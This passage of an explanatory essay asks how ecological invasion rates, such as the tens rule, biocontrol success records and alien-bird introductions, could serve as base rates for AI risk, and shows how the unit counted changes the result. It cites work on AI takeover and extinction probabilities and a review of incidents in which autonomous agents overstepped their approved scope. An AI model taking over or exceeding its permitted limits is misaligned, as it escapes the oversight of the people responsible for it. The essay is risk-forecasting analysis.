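# What counts as one introduction when invasion rates are applied to AI deployments

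## What invasion rates count, and four ways to count AI introductions

An invasive species, in the usual sense, is an organism that people have carried outside its native range and that then spreads and does harm, such as the Burmese python in the Florida Everglades. Most species that people move never become invasive. Many die out soon after they arrive, and only some of those that form lasting populations do any damage worth recording. Ecologists have spent decades estimating the share of species that reach each stage. These invasion rates are among the few statistics on how often a newcomer with unfamiliar abilities establishes itself in a system that had no time to adapt to it.

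Some people who study the risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, have borrowed that record. They treat past invasions as a reference class, a set of past cases used to estimate the chance of some outcome in a new case. The base rate is how often that outcome occurred in the set. If one introduced species in a hundred ends up doing serious harm, they reason, then perhaps one AI introduction in a hundred will too. But "one AI introduction" has no settled meaning. A company may release one model, other organisations may train two hundred altered versions of it, and all of these together may run as a hundred thousand separate copies. Anyone who applies the one-in-a-hundred figure has to decide which of these to count as the unit of introduction, and the estimate depends far more on that choice than on the exact rate.

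### How ecologists build an introduction rate

An introduction rate is the number of cases in which some outcome happened divided by the total number of cases in which it could have happened.

The numerator of an invasion rate can count either establishment, the point at which an introduced population sustains itself without further introductions, or harm. The word "invasive" doesn't clearly distinguish the two. For this reason, *A conceptual classification scheme of invasion science* (Musseau, Bernard-Verdier and colleagues, 2024) leaves the word out of its headings and separates "establishment and spread" from "impact". Under the Convention on Biological Diversity, an international treaty, an invasive species must threaten biological diversity as well as spread; other definitions require only spread. An "invasion rate" can therefore measure spread or damage, depending on who computed it.

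Software needs its own test for establishment. Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, model populations of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) with equations from ecology. In their account, one successful copy is not enough for a self-sustaining population, because additions have to outpace the losses that occur when agents run out of computing budget, lose their access or are shut down by an operator. AI can also do harm without becoming established, whereas ecologists usually count harmful species among the established ones, which makes harm a later stage. A chatbot can give dangerous advice to thousands of people without ever sustaining itself anywhere, and a rate of "harmful establishment" would not include it.

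An ecologist has more choices for the denominator, and can count species, introduction events or individuals. An introduction event is one arrival or release of a group of individuals of a species at a place and time. Propagule pressure is ecologists' term for the total number of individuals introduced, which depends on the number of events and the size of each. The python shows how much these counts can differ. *Python Hunting*, a 2025 law article by Stone and Stone, cites research that traces the Everglades population most plausibly to a release of relatively few pet snakes before 1985. By species, that is one trial and one success. By introduction event, it is one success among all the times an owner let a python go, and nobody recorded how many there were. By individuals, the denominator is every python released in southern Florida, and the rate is lower still.

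That number is often missing because many failed introductions leave no record. The denominator is then too small and the rate too high.

The invasion rate also depends on the size of the area counted. Pfadenhauer and Bradley (2024), in *Quantifying vulnerability to plant invasion across global ecosystems*, computed the share of established alien plants that do harm, and found an average of 17% by country and 25% by continent. Part of the difference may come from how the species are counted. Suppose the same ten alien plants grow in Spain and Portugal, and one chokes rivers in Spain while a different one overruns pasture in Portugal. Each country has a rate of 10%, but the peninsula as a whole has a rate of 20%, with no change in how the plants behave. Islands also had higher rates than mainlands at both scales, so location matters apart from size. NE CASC's *Revisiting the “Tens Rule”* (2024),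 a summary of the work from an American climate research centre, gives an average of only 11.1% for the northeastern states and nearby Canadian provinces.

*Editorial for the Special Issue “Plant Invasions Across Scales”* (Jelaska and Šajna, 2026) repeats the worldwide totals of IPBES, the intergovernmental science body on biodiversity. IPBES counts 37,000 established alien species, of which 3,500, or about 9.5%, have negative impacts. This figure does not simply continue the climb in the plant rates. It is hardly comparable with them, because the totals include animals and other organisms as well as plants and rely on IPBES's own evidence of harm.

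Finally, a rate can be measured per unit of time instead of per trial. Hawaii gains roughly 17 to 20 newly established species a year, according to *Resident Parasitoids and Biotic Resistance to Invasive Species in Hawaiʻi*. That figure is useful to a quarantine officer, but nobody can convert it into a chance per introduction without knowing how many species arrived and failed to establish.

The same division appears in work on AI. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) separates two sources of danger in a model of how humans might irreversibly lose control over AI. State hazard builds up each month that people use a model of a given capability. Step hazard builds up with each advance in capability, because each advance means training a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows. Both kinds of hazard add up to a total H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). A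 hazard of 0.01 a month for a year gives H = 0.12 and a probability of about 11%. A forecaster who treats a monthly hazard as a hazard per new model, or the reverse, gets a wrong answer even if the original number was right.

### The tens rule

The best-known invasion rate is the tens rule, which the ecologists Mark Williamson and Alastair Fitter set out in 1996. It follows species through four states. An imported species is one that people have brought into a country, perhaps in a cage or a greenhouse. An introduced species has got out into the wild, at least for a while. An established species has a self-sustaining population there. A pest is an established species that does economic damage. Under the rule, about one species in ten passes each step, so a thousand imported species lead to about a hundred introduced ones, ten established ones and one pest.

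Williamson and Fitter used "one in ten" loosely, to mean anything from 5% to 20%. The range of outcomes widens with each step because the rates are multiplied together. A thousand imports yield 0.125 pests on average if the rate is 5% at every step and 8 if it is 20%, a 64-fold difference.

The commonly quoted 1% covers only the last two steps, from introduced species to pest. The figure is 0.1% when counted from import. Writers do not always start the chain at the same place. *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* gives a tenth as the share of imported organisms that establish, which skips the step from imported to introduced. It makes an exception for insects and other agents released on purpose against weeds, 61% of which establish. The starting point would matter for AI too. A model that a developer has trained and is testing on sealed machines looks much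 like an imported animal still in its cage, and whether it belongs in the denominator affects the rate even before anyone decides how to count copies.

At every stage of the chain, the unit counted is a species in a region. A bird species that settlers released forty times counts as one, and so does a species that escaped once from an aviary.

Jeschke and Pyšek (2018), in *Tens rule*, pooled 102 tests from 65 publications and found no support for the rule. They proposed instead that about 25% of alien plants and invertebrates and about 50% of alien vertebrates pass each step of invasion. Pfadenhauer and Bradley found that from 7.2% to 33.8% of established alien plants become harmful in well-sampled places.

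### Invasions as a reference class for AI

In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), the economist Zach Freitas-Groff gathered reference classes for estimating the chance that superhuman artificial general intelligence (AGI) causes human extinction or takes over the resources that humans now control. The most heavily weighted class was the arrival of a "relatively superintelligent" species. Freitas-Groff counts invasive mammals as well as humans in this class, because invasive mammals suddenly bring new capabilities into an ecosystem even when they are not more intelligent in general.

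The invasion benchmarks come mainly from birds on islands. Each mammal predator introduced raises the probability that a given bird species goes extinct by roughly 0.6 percentage points, while each mammal herbivore does not raise it. When these rates are applied to AI, humanity takes the place of the bird species. The underlying data come from a 2004 study by the ecologist Tim Blackburn and colleagues, who counted predator *species*, and only those that had established on the island. The 0.6 points is therefore the risk from a predator that has already established. To estimate the risk from one that has only arrived, a forecaster would have to multiply that figure by the chance of establishment.

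Freitas-Groff's treatment of humans shows how changing the unit changes a rate, though that was not its purpose. About half of the world's megafauna (very large animal) species went extinct shortly after humans arrived. If humans are the only trial, the base rate is 50%. But there are eight species of great ape, and Freitas-Groff knows of no extinctions that the other seven caused, so the average per great ape species is 6.25%. The average across about 450 primate species is 0.11%. All three figures use the same extinctions and differ only in how many species count as comparable newcomers.

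The document also distinguishes the risk within ten years, the risk within fifty years and the risk per event. For the species class, the weighted averages are 1.6%, 6.7% and 8.9% respectively, and the event is the whole lifetime of the new species. Freitas-Groff assumes that AGI will act faster than humans do and rescales the years in the biological record to match.

For a separate class, built from recorded AI incidents rather than invasions, the average chance of an incident that kills everyone is 0.07% over fifty years and about one in 900,000 per "AI invention". The risk over an invention's whole life should be larger than its risk over fifty years, but here it is about 640 times smaller. Freitas-Groff concedes that the estimates do not always fall in the expected order and attributes this to the difficulty of defining an "event", which is the same problem of choosing a unit and is left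 unresolved in the document. Freitas-Groff also labels the AI-incident estimates a poor fit, so the one-in-900,000 figure deserves little trust as an estimate.

The computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt uses invasions more qualitatively, to help identify which technologies deserve worry. In *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*, Steinhardt counts 11 events since 1500 that each killed at least 1% of the world's people within a decade, or about a 2% chance of one each year, and then asks what drives such events and the extinctions of other species. One group of causes is novel, well-adapted organisms that replicate themselves, which includes invasive species, epidemics and new predators. AI resembles that group because it can copy itself and adapt quickly to new data. Steinhardt's numerical rates are all per year, so they don't give a probability per introduction.

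Steinhardt observes that most predators never drive their prey extinct, because the prey evolve defences. Extinction usually requires a predator that enters a place where the prey are unprepared and that can live on several species, so it does not starve as one of them grows rare. The danger therefore depends on both the newcomer and the place it enters, and a unit that counts only newcomers leaves out the place.

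Other writers compare AI to invasive species without calculating a rate. The essay *Precedents for the Unprecedented* cites rabbits in Australia, brown tree snakes on Guam and rats on oceanic islands as precedents for a superintelligent AI taking over. These are all successful invasions, and a rate would also require a count of the introductions that failed. Stone and Stone compare the pythons with AI-driven machines that their owners abandon, such as delivery robots, and propose rules modelled on Florida's controls on exotic animals. Their licences would cover the inventor, the invention, its production, the person who imports or owns it, and each individual machine, which would carry a tag like an animal. Calculating a rate requires choosing one of these levels to count, although a regulator can license at several at once.

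A limited search found no published conversion of an invasion rate into a rate per AI release, variant, instance or environment, though one may exist. Without such a conversion, a forecaster who quotes "1% of introductions" for AI is assuming a unit without stating it.

### Four candidate units

A model release is a version of a model's weights or behaviour that a developer makes available to users, including an update to an existing product. Weights are the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it responds. For example, a developer might replace the model behind a chat assistant overnight, and the next morning everyone who opens the app finds the same change in how it answers.

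A fine-tuned variant is an existing base model that someone has trained further. For example, a hospital might download an open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights for others to use, and train it on old discharge letters until it drafts new ones in the hospital's style. The original developer may never learn that this variant exists.

An agent instance is one running copy of a model with its own task, tools and memory. If a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a bug and a colleague asks the same assistant to write a test, they start two instances with identical weights. Counting instances still requires a rule, because an agent may hand parts of its job to helper agents. Crawley and Tanaka count a controller and its helpers as one when they act as one system, and they do not count machines, software processes or single requests to a model. The numbers can be large.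 They cite a case in which OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem.

A deployment environment is the organisation, permissions, tools, network access and safeguards within which instances run. An accountancy firm that lets AI assistants read its invoices and email, but not make payments, is one environment. The case for counting environments resembles Steinhardt's point about unprepared prey. In *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents*, Bouke (2026) expresses the chance that an agent oversteps its limits as the chance that it makes an attempt multiplied by the chance that the environment lets the attempt succeed. If either is zero, the agent stays within its limits. Bouke reviewed 22 reported incidents and found that in 20 of them the environment had allowed an effect outside the agent's approved scope.

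Releases, variants and instances are nested, much as individual animals belong to a population and populations to a species. One release may give rise to hundreds of variants, and each variant may run as thousands of instances. A base model and everything derived from it form a lineage.

A single environment, such as the accountancy firm, may use one company's model for email and another's for bookkeeping, and each of those models also runs in thousands of other firms. Neither unit contains the other, so statisticians would call models and environments crossed. Counting environments therefore groups the same running systems in a different way, rather than giving a coarser count of instances or a finer count of releases.

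Because every running agent belongs to some model and some environment, a single incident shows up in all four counts. If there are 10 releases, 500 environments, 2,000 variants and 1 million instances, and one instance does serious harm, the incident rate can correctly be given as 10% of releases, 0.2% of environments, 0.05% of variants or 0.0001% of instances.

### One rate, four answers

We can also reverse the calculation using the same four counts. We assume that one introduction has a 1% chance of ending in harmful establishment, as in the tens rule, and apply that chance to each unit.

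The expected number of harmful establishments is the number of trials, N, times the probability p that a trial ends in one. Each trial is harmless with probability 1 − p, so all N are harmless with probability (1 − p)^N, and the chance of at least one harmful establishment is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For ten releases with p = 1%, that is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 9.6%.

| Unit of introduction | Trials (N) | Expected harmful establishments at 1% | Chance of at least one, given independence |
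|---|---|---|---|
| Model release | 10 | 0.1 | 9.6% |
| Deployment environment | 500 | 5 | 99.3% |
| Fine-tuned variant | 2,000 | 20 | nearly 100% |
| Agent instance | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | nearly 100% |

Every row describes the same imagined world, but a forecaster would call harmful establishment unlikely when counting releases and almost certain when counting environments.

The choice of unit affects the expected counts far more than disputes about the biological rate do. If plants and invertebrates pass each step 25% of the time, as Jeschke and Pyšek propose, 6.25% pass two successive steps, rather than 1%. If vertebrates pass each step 50% of the time, 25% pass both. Those corrections multiply the expected counts by about 6 and 25, while counting instances instead of releases multiplies them by 100,000.

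The bottom row is also clearly wrong. Companies already run enormous numbers of agents, and nobody has recorded thousands of harmful, self-sustaining AI populations, so the rate per instance cannot be 1%. This doesn't show that 1% is the right rate per release, but it does show that a rate for one unit cannot be applied unchanged to another. In the example, each release runs as 100,000 instances on average. For a release to carry a 1% risk, each instance would have to carry a risk of about one in ten million, and even that conversion assumes the instances' risks are independent.

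The formula makes the same assumption, called independence, that the outcome of one trial does not change the probability of another's. Throws of a die are independent, but checking a thousand photocopies of one page for a misprint does not give a thousand independent trials, because a misprint on the page appears on every copy. Copies of an AI model are more like the photocopies. They share weights, so a flaw in the weights is present in every copy, although the copies work on different tasks and may not all meet the situation that brings the flaw out.

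Bouke, who applies the same formula to a group of agents, warns that their outcomes may not be independent even if the agents can't communicate, because a common model, a shared environment or a task that is equally hard for all of them can still link the results. Without independence, the formula no longer applies, and we know only that the chance of at least one harmful outcome is between p and Np, or between p and 100% if Np exceeds 1. That range is 1% to 10% for the ten releases and 1% to 100% for the million instances.

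Suppose all million instances ran on one model and were so alike that either all of them established harmfully or none did. At the low end of that range, the expected number would still be 10,000, because an average does not depend on whether the instances are independent. But the actual number would never be 10,000. There would be a 99% chance of no harmful establishments and a 1% chance of a million. Real deployments fall somewhere between this case and a million independent instances, and finding out where requires measuring how often AI systems fail together.

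## Biological control releases: one record, several success rates

Biologists can compare how often single attempts succeed with how often groups of attempts do in one large set of introductions, the releases made for classical biological control. In this practice, people collect a natural enemy of a pest or weed in the region the pest came from and release it where the pest is causing trouble, hoping that it will establish and keep the pest down for good. Most of these control agents are insects that eat a weed or attack another insect. Others are mites, worms or fungi.

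### Why the failures are on record

People usually notice an escaped pet or a stowaway seed only if it survives, but a biological control agent is documented before its release. *Classical biological control of insect pests of trees* (Kenis, Hurley and colleagues, 2017) lists the usual steps. Researchers survey the pest's enemies in its home region, bring promising ones into quarantine, test what else they attack and apply for permission to release them. They later return to the release sites to check whether the agent has established. If they find nothing, the release still has a recorded date, place and source, so the failure is counted in the denominator of the success rate.

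For weeds, the main record is a catalogue that the Australian researcher Mic Julien first published in 1982. *Biological Control of Weeds* (Winston, Schwarzländer and colleagues, 2014) updated it through 2012, partly with unpublished information from the people who made the releases. For insect pests, the entomologist David Greathead compiled the BIOCAT database from published reports going back to the nineteenth century.

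Neither record is complete. Researchers probably publish successes more readily than failures, which biases the rates in BIOCAT upward. But BIOCAT also counts an introduction with no reported result as one that did not establish, which biases them downward. The Oregon entomologist Eric Coombs, in the foreword to the weed catalogue, estimates from experience that about a third of the agents reported as failures were later found alive.

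The success rate can depend a good deal on how unknown outcomes are counted. *Summary of classical biological control introductions of entomopathogens and nematodes* (2020) covers 164 programmes that released disease organisms or parasitic worms against insects and mites. Only 119 had reported results, and in those 71% of the agents established. If each programme is one trial, the rate is between about 52% and 79%, depending on whether all 45 programmes without reported results failed or succeeded.

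### What counts as one release

The weed record through 2012 contains 1,555 releases of 468 agent species against 175 weeds. Establishment followed 982 of the releases (63.2%), and 332 of the species (70.9%) established at least once. The species rate is higher because a species counts as a success if any of its releases established. A beetle that dies out in Fiji but establishes in Australia counts as one failure and one success in the release rate, but only as a success in the species rate.

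In this record, repeat releases of a species count separately only if they took place in different countries, used insects from different sources, targeted different weeds, or happened more than five years apart. For example, the State of Oregon recommends 100 to 200 larvae for each release of the toadflax defoliating moth. If land managers made ten such releases across Oregon in one summer, with larvae from the same source and against the same weed, they would be a single entry in the catalogue.

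Each of these rules would need a counterpart for AI:

- **Country.** The nearest match is the deployment environment. A model that moves from a software firm to a hospital meets new conditions, much as a beetle meets a different climate.
- **Source.** Insects of one species from two places can differ genetically, and one population may suit the new climate better. Fine-tuned variants of one base model differ in a similar way.
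- **Target weed.** This would correspond to the task. A model that handles complaints and then payroll at the same firm would make two trials, although neither the model nor the environment need have changed.
- **Five years.** A long gap gives conditions time to change. For AI five years is far too long, since a developer may replace a model several times in one year. A better rule might start a new trial when an organisation changes the safeguards around a model it already uses.

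Together, the rules would define one AI trial as one variant doing one kind of task in one environment during one period, regardless of how many copies are running. This is a workable unit that is finer than a model release but coarser than an agent instance.

Winston and colleagues also give a repeat release its own entry if it establishes after an earlier one failed, and iBiocontrol, the catalogue's current online version, keeps this rule. Suppose a country releases the same beetle, from the same source and against the same weed, in three successive springs. The three attempts can share one entry if they all fail, but if the third succeeds, there are two entries, one failure and one success, and the apparent success rate is 50% although only one attempt in three worked. To the extent that the total includes such entries, 63.2% overstates the success rate per attempt. An AI incident log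 would have the same bias if an agent's blocked attempts shared one record but each successful attempt got its own.

### The insect record, and two mistakes with units

BIOCAT uses a simpler unit, counting each agent species in each country as one introduction, dated by the first year of release. Kenis and colleagues report that, by this count, 2,384 agent species accounted for 6,158 introductions against 588 insect pests up to 2010. About a third of the introductions established, and 620, or 10.1%, gave satisfactory control, meaning that growers needed other methods only occasionally or not at all. But 172 of the 588 pests, or 29.3%, came under satisfactory control in at least one country.

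| Record | Unit | Number | Outcome | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weeds | Release | 1,555 | Agent established | 63.2% |
| Weeds | Agent species | 468 | Established at least once | 70.9% |
| Weeds | Target weed | 175 | Some control in at least one place | 65.7% |
| Insect pests | Introduction | 6,158 | Agent established | 32.6% |
| Insect pests | Introduction | 6,158 | Satisfactory control | 10.1% |
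| Insect pests | Target pest | 588 | Satisfactory control at least once | 29.3% |

Specialists have confused these units too. When David and Annette Greathead described BIOCAT in 1992, they reported that 421 pest species were under control. A recount of the updated database found only 172, despite 18 more years of releases. The 1992 figure was most likely a count of control programmes, in which a pest brought under control in two countries is counted twice. There were 440 such programmes by 2010. Apparently nobody had challenged the 1992 figure before the recount.

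The other mistake is in *An Alternative Perspective for the Theory of Biological Control* (Mills 2018), which gives a failure rate of 74% (1,764 of 2,384) for species released against insects and other arthropods. The 1,764 is exactly the 2,384 *species* minus the 620 successful *introductions*. But many of those successes belong to the same few species. The vedalia beetle, an Australian ladybird, first controlled cottony cushion scale, a citrus pest, in California, and UC Riverside reports that it went on to do so in 55 countries. The calculation subtracts such a species once for every success, so the real failure rate per species must be higher than 74%. *Benefits and Risks of Native and Exotic Biological Control Agents* does count by species for Latin America, and found that 57 of the 387 species introduced there had significantly reduced a pest, which leaves a failure rate of 85%.

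### Converting one rate into another

The 6,158 introductions targeted 588 pests, an average of about 10.5 per pest. If every pest had faced exactly that many, and each introduction had an independent 10.1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success against a given pest would have been 1 − 0.899^10.5, or about 67%. Nearly 400 pests would have come under control, more than twice the actual 172.

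The weed agents show the same kind of gap. Each species had about 3.3 releases on average, and each release had a 63.2% chance of establishing. The formula gives 1 − 0.368^3.3, so about 96% of species should have established somewhere, but only 70.9% did.

The error also occurs in the other direction. Someone who knew only that 29.3% of pests came under control, after an average of 10.5 introductions each, would infer a success rate of about 3.3% per introduction, a third of the true rate. For the weed agents, the same method gives 31% per release, about half the true rate.

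### Why the conversion fails

Part of the gap may come from uneven numbers of introductions per pest. Suppose two pests share twenty introductions, each with an independent 10.1% chance of success. If each pest gets ten, each has a 66% chance of coming under control. If one gets nineteen and the other gets one, the chances are 87% and 10%, and the average falls to 48%. The nineteenth introduction adds little because one of the first eighteen has probably already succeeded.

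Real releases are very uneven. Lantana, a flowering shrub that became a weed across the tropics, has had 44 agent species released against it, while 55 of the 175 target weeds have had only one. Unevenness could even explain the whole gap in the weed record. If 370 of the 468 agent species had one release each, the other 98 had about twelve each, and every release had an independent 63.2% chance of establishing, then 70.9% of the species would establish, which is the observed share. A similarly lopsided split would reproduce the insect figure. These splits are hypothetical, but they are consistent with the averages.

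Introductions may also succeed or fail together because something about the agent or the pest affects all of them. Kenis and colleagues describe a North American campaign against the balsam woolly adelgid, a sap-sucking insect that attacks fir trees. People released more than 700,000 predators of about 33 species without gaining significant control. Trees that did not evolve alongside a pest may lack defences against it, in which case adding another predator may do little good. BIOCAT therefore contains a long run of failures that all involve the same pest.

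A single agent can also fail repeatedly. Seehausen, Afonso and colleagues (2021), in *Classical biological control against insect pests in Europe*, report that people introduced the two-spotted stink bug to Europe 19 times against the Colorado potato beetle, and it never established. In their data, agents released against pests of herbaceous plants, such as potatoes, established 19.5% of the time. At that rate, 19 independent attempts would all fail only about 1.6% of the time. They chose the bug as an example because of its bad record, so this small probability is weaker evidence than it looks. Still, the bug was probably unsuited to Europe, since 19 failures are harder to explain by bad luck.

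Successes also cluster by pest. The 620 successful introductions in BIOCAT were against only 172 pests, an average of 3.6 each. If every pest had received the same number of introductions and each introduction had succeeded or failed independently, the average would be about 1.6 per controlled pest. Some of the difference arises because two agents that jointly control a pest count as two successes.

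If each introduction had an independent chance of success, pests that faced more agents should come under control more often. Denoth, Frid and Myers (2002), in *Multiple agents in biological control*, looked for that pattern in 59 projects against weeds and 108 against insects. Success against weeds rose with the number of agents. Success against insects didn't, and agents in those projects established less often when there were several of them. Denoth and colleagues suggest that the agents may interfere with each other. Alternatively, people may try more agents against the pests that are hardest to control, which would produce the same pattern without competition between agents.

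That possibility depends on how people decide whether to try again. They may repeat what worked. The vedalia beetle's later releases followed its success in California, and Kenis and colleagues attribute the high success rates of the early 1900s to repeated use of a few proven agents. Suppose biologists try two new beetles once each. One succeeds, so ten more countries import it, and it succeeds in all of them. The other fails and nobody uses it again. The success rate is 11 out of 12 per introduction, or 92%, but only 50% per species. The two rates can differ this way even if one country's result has no effect on another's, because the first result determines how many trials each beetle gets.

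Repeating a failed release until it works has the opposite effect. The toadflax moth failed to establish in Oregon's Deschutes County in 1983. According to the State of Oregon, it was reintroduced in several counties until observers confirmed a population in Wallowa County in 2005. It has established in one of the eight counties where it was released, a rate of 12.5% by county, but it counts as a success when the state is scored by species. Even that success may not be due to the releases, because the Wallowa moths may have flown in from Washington. The State of Oregon lists 67 of 77 released agent species as established, a rate of 87% that doesn't count the failed releases of species that later established.

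### What the averages cannot separate

The expected and observed figures can differ because some pests were targeted by more introductions than others, because introductions against the same pest tended to succeed or fail together, or because earlier results affected whether anyone tried again. The total numbers of introductions and pests and the two success rates are not enough to work out how much each factor contributed. That requires a record of each attempt, in order.

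Seehausen and colleagues grouped the 780 BIOCAT introductions in Europe, North Africa and the Middle East into 416 pairs, each made up of one agent species and one target pest. Agents established in 41.8% of introductions, but only 31.7% of pairs had even one establishment. This is the reverse of the pattern in the weed record, and uneven numbers of introductions per pair cannot alone explain it. If every introduction had an independent 41.8% chance of establishing, a pair with one introduction would succeed 41.8% of the time and a pair with more would succeed more often, so the expected rate by pair would be at least 41.8%.

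About 74% of the pairs had only one introduction, and the rest had at least two. If each introduction independently had a 41.8% chance of success, two would produce at least one success 66% of the time. The expected success rate by pair would then be at least 48%, well above the observed 31.7%. The chance of success must therefore have differed between pairs, and the pairs with better chances must have received more introductions, perhaps because people reused agents that had already worked.

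Even these figures do not show how much people chose introductions because earlier ones had succeeded. Seehausen and colleagues fitted a statistical model that gave each agent species and each pest its own underlying chance of success, so that repeated attempts were not treated as independent. They found that establishment became more likely as the number of introductions in a pair rose. More attempts may have brought in more genetic variety or reached a more suitable climate, but Seehausen and colleagues warn that agents may also have been introduced more often because they had succeeded elsewhere. Kenis and colleagues warn that statistical tests of their own comparisons can make a difference look more certain than it is, because the tests treat thousands of BIOCAT entries as separate evidence when many repeat the same agent or pest.

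AI deployments probably have all of these features. A few models run in many organisations, while most variants run in only a few. Copies of a model share its flaws, and companies expand their use of systems that do well in trials and drop those that do badly. Suppose a forecaster knows that 1% of deployments lead to a failure and that the average model has 100 deployments. Under the independence formula, 63% of models will fail somewhere. The true share could be far lower if a few widely used models account for most of the failures, but the forecaster can't tell from the two averages whether they do.

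### Agents chosen to establish

The success rates are a poor guide to AI. Control agents are a known exception to the tens rule. They establish much more often than accidental arrivals because biologists look for agents from a similar climate, rear them, release them where their food is abundant and often try again after a failure.

The meaning of success also differs. Satisfactory control means severe harm to the pest, and people chose each agent because they expected it to cause that harm. The 10.1% is therefore the rate at which agents suppressed the species they were chosen to control. Harm to other species was much rarer. *What Magnitude Are Observed Non-Target Impacts from Weed Biocontrol?* found that 4 of 512 weed agents, or 0.8%, had reduced populations of plants they were not meant to attack. The unit matters here too, since 11 of the 140 reported cases of an agent feeding on such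 a plant, or about 8%, were that serious. Both figures reflect decades of tests designed to reject agents that might eat the wrong plants, although the standards were lower when people released the most harmful agents.

AI developers also select and test what they release, but they select mainly for usefulness to customers. They don't select models for the ability to survive without an operator, whereas biologists want beetles that can survive without a keeper. Their safety tests also have a much shorter history than feeding trials on thistles. So neither the 63.2% nor the 0.8% can serve as a base rate for AI. The difficulty of converting between units does apply to AI, because grouped and repeated trials cause it for models as well as beetles.

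## Alien birds and flour beetles: species, place, and the number and size of introductions

In the biological control records, introductions tend to succeed or fail in groups, but the totals don't show whether the agent, the target or the place is responsible. Ecologists can get closer to an answer with records of alien birds, meaning birds that people have moved outside their native range. Many of these records give the species, the place and the number of birds released, so a researcher can compare one species across many places, or many species in one place. If the outcome depends mainly on the newcomer, a thousand deployments of one AI model are closer to one trial than to a thousand, whereas if it depends mainly on the place, each new deployment environment is more like a separate trial.

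### Records and introductions

*The global avian invasions atlas, a database of alien bird distributions worldwide* (Dyer, Redding and Blackburn, 2017) describes the largest collection of such accounts. The atlas holds 27,723 records of 971 species in 230 countries and administrative areas, with dates from about 6000 BCE to 2014. Its compilers searched libraries and wrote to 603 experts, and they included both failed and successful introductions.

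A record in the atlas is one species in one location according to one reference, which is not the same as one introduction. If three books mention the same parrots in the same city, the atlas has three records. A single book could also yield two records for a population that was released in 1900 and had spread by 1950. Some records describe birds that nobody released in that country, because they flew in from an alien population next door. The compilers left out lone escapees, such as a macaw that Blackburn saw flying down an English high street. Most lone escapees presumably die without breeding, so leaving them out removes failures from the denominator.

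Wang and Liu (2021), in *Behavioral innovation promotes alien bird invasions*, treat the records as introduction events. They count 9,899 successes and 2,370 failures across 247 species, a success rate of 81%. That is probably too high as a rate per introduction, because a thriving population appears in more records than a flock that died out in its first winter. Counting AI incidents by the number of news stories about them would be a similar mistake.

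### Place, species and founding numbers

In 2019, David Redding and colleagues used the atlas to study more than 4,000 introductions of over 700 bird species. Blackburn, who led the group, explains the design in *What makes a successful alien introduction?* For each introduction, the researchers recorded the species' traits, its position in the bird family tree and the number of birds that founded the population. They also recorded the location's climate, its native and alien species, the human impact on it and how closely its climate matched that of the bird's home range. They analysed all of these factors in one statistical model, which allowed for the fact that species are not independent of one another, and neither are locations. Analysing the factors together matters because people don't choose destinations at random. If they tended to send hardy species to mild places, an analysis of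 species alone would mistake the effect of the places for an effect of the birds' traits.

Conditions at the location explained most of the variation in establishment, though species traits and founding numbers also had an effect. The most important conditions were human impact and climate match. Birds were also more likely to establish where other kinds of alien species had already done so. Within one place, the outcome can still depend on the species. For example, the European starling established in New Zealand, but the European robin failed to.

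The ranking depends on how one groups the causes. In *The relationship between propagule pressure and establishment success in alien bird populations*, Blackburn, Cassey and colleagues (2020) point out that location came first in that study only when all its features were added together. The founding number explained more than any other single variable.

Wang and Liu reach a different ranking with data from the same atlas. They find that the founding number has the strongest effect, followed by a species' record of inventing new ways to feed. The difference between the new and native environments has a weaker effect. Their ranking may differ partly because they calculated one success rate for each species, averaged over all the places where people introduced it. A bird that thrives in Portugal and dies out in Norway gets a 50% success rate, which hides the difference between the two countries.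 A study that gave each AI model a single average incident rate would also hide the differences between hospitals and software firms.

Blackburn and colleagues give effect sizes from an older set of 832 bird introductions with recorded founding numbers. In a simple analysis, ten times as many birds multiplied the odds of establishment (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by about 1.4. Allowing for differences between bird orders, families and locations raised the multiplier to about 2.6. Game birds such as pheasants and quail, which made up almost half of the introductions, probably account for some of the change. People tended to release them in large numbers, but they established less often than other birds for a given founding number, so many of the biggest releases involved birds with poor prospects.

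A multiplier of 2.6 is much smaller than it would be if each bird had an independent chance of founding a population. Suppose a small release has a 28% chance of establishing, the actual rate in the smallest size class of the 832. With independent chances, a release ten times as large would fail only if ten such groups all failed, so it would succeed 1 − 0.72^10, or about 96%, of the time. The fitted multiplier gives about 50%. Birds in one release belong to the same species and face the same weather, food and predators, so a place that doesn't suit one of them tends not to suit the others.

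The number of founding birds explained 12.5% of the variation in outcomes. Adding order, family and location raised the total to 48%, so these groupings explained nearly three times as much as the number of birds did. More than half of the variation remained unexplained and could reflect luck and unrecorded conditions.

Moulton and Cropper (2019), in *Propagule pressure does not consistently predict the outcomes of exotic bird introductions*, examined the same 832 introductions and found no support for founding numbers as the main cause of success. One of their analyses covered only releases of 2 to 10 birds, a range too narrow to reveal much. The other sorted the introductions into 38 size classes, which held between 4 and 227 introductions each. Blackburn and colleagues found a clear effect in those same classes when they weighted each class by its number of introductions.

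Moulton and Cropper raise a stronger concern about repeated releases. Historical founding numbers are often the sum of several releases of one species at one location. If people released more birds after an early success, the recorded total for a successful population would exceed the number it needed to establish. Similarly, repeated use of a proven beetle in biological control raises the success rate per introduction. Blackburn and colleagues reply that founding numbers also predict success among birds released only once, and that early success did not consistently lead to more releases.

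### How large a place is

The rate also depends on where a place's boundary is drawn, as the difference between Pfadenhauer and Bradley's country and continent averages for plants showed. The kind of place matters more than its size. NE CASC reports rates from 7.2% on some mainlands to about 33% on tropical islands. Pfadenhauer and Bradley also found higher rates on tropical mainlands, although many ecologists had expected the tropics' diversity of native species to keep newcomers out. They advise managers to use a rate that fits the receiving environment instead of a single global figure.

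A deployment environment needs a defined boundary too. Suppose a company has fifty teams, each with its own AI agents and permissions, and each team independently has a 1% chance of a serious incident in a year. The company then has about a 39% chance of at least one. Both figures are correct, but a forecaster who multiplied the company's rate by the number of teams would expect about twenty incidents a year instead of one every two years.

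### A species' record in other countries

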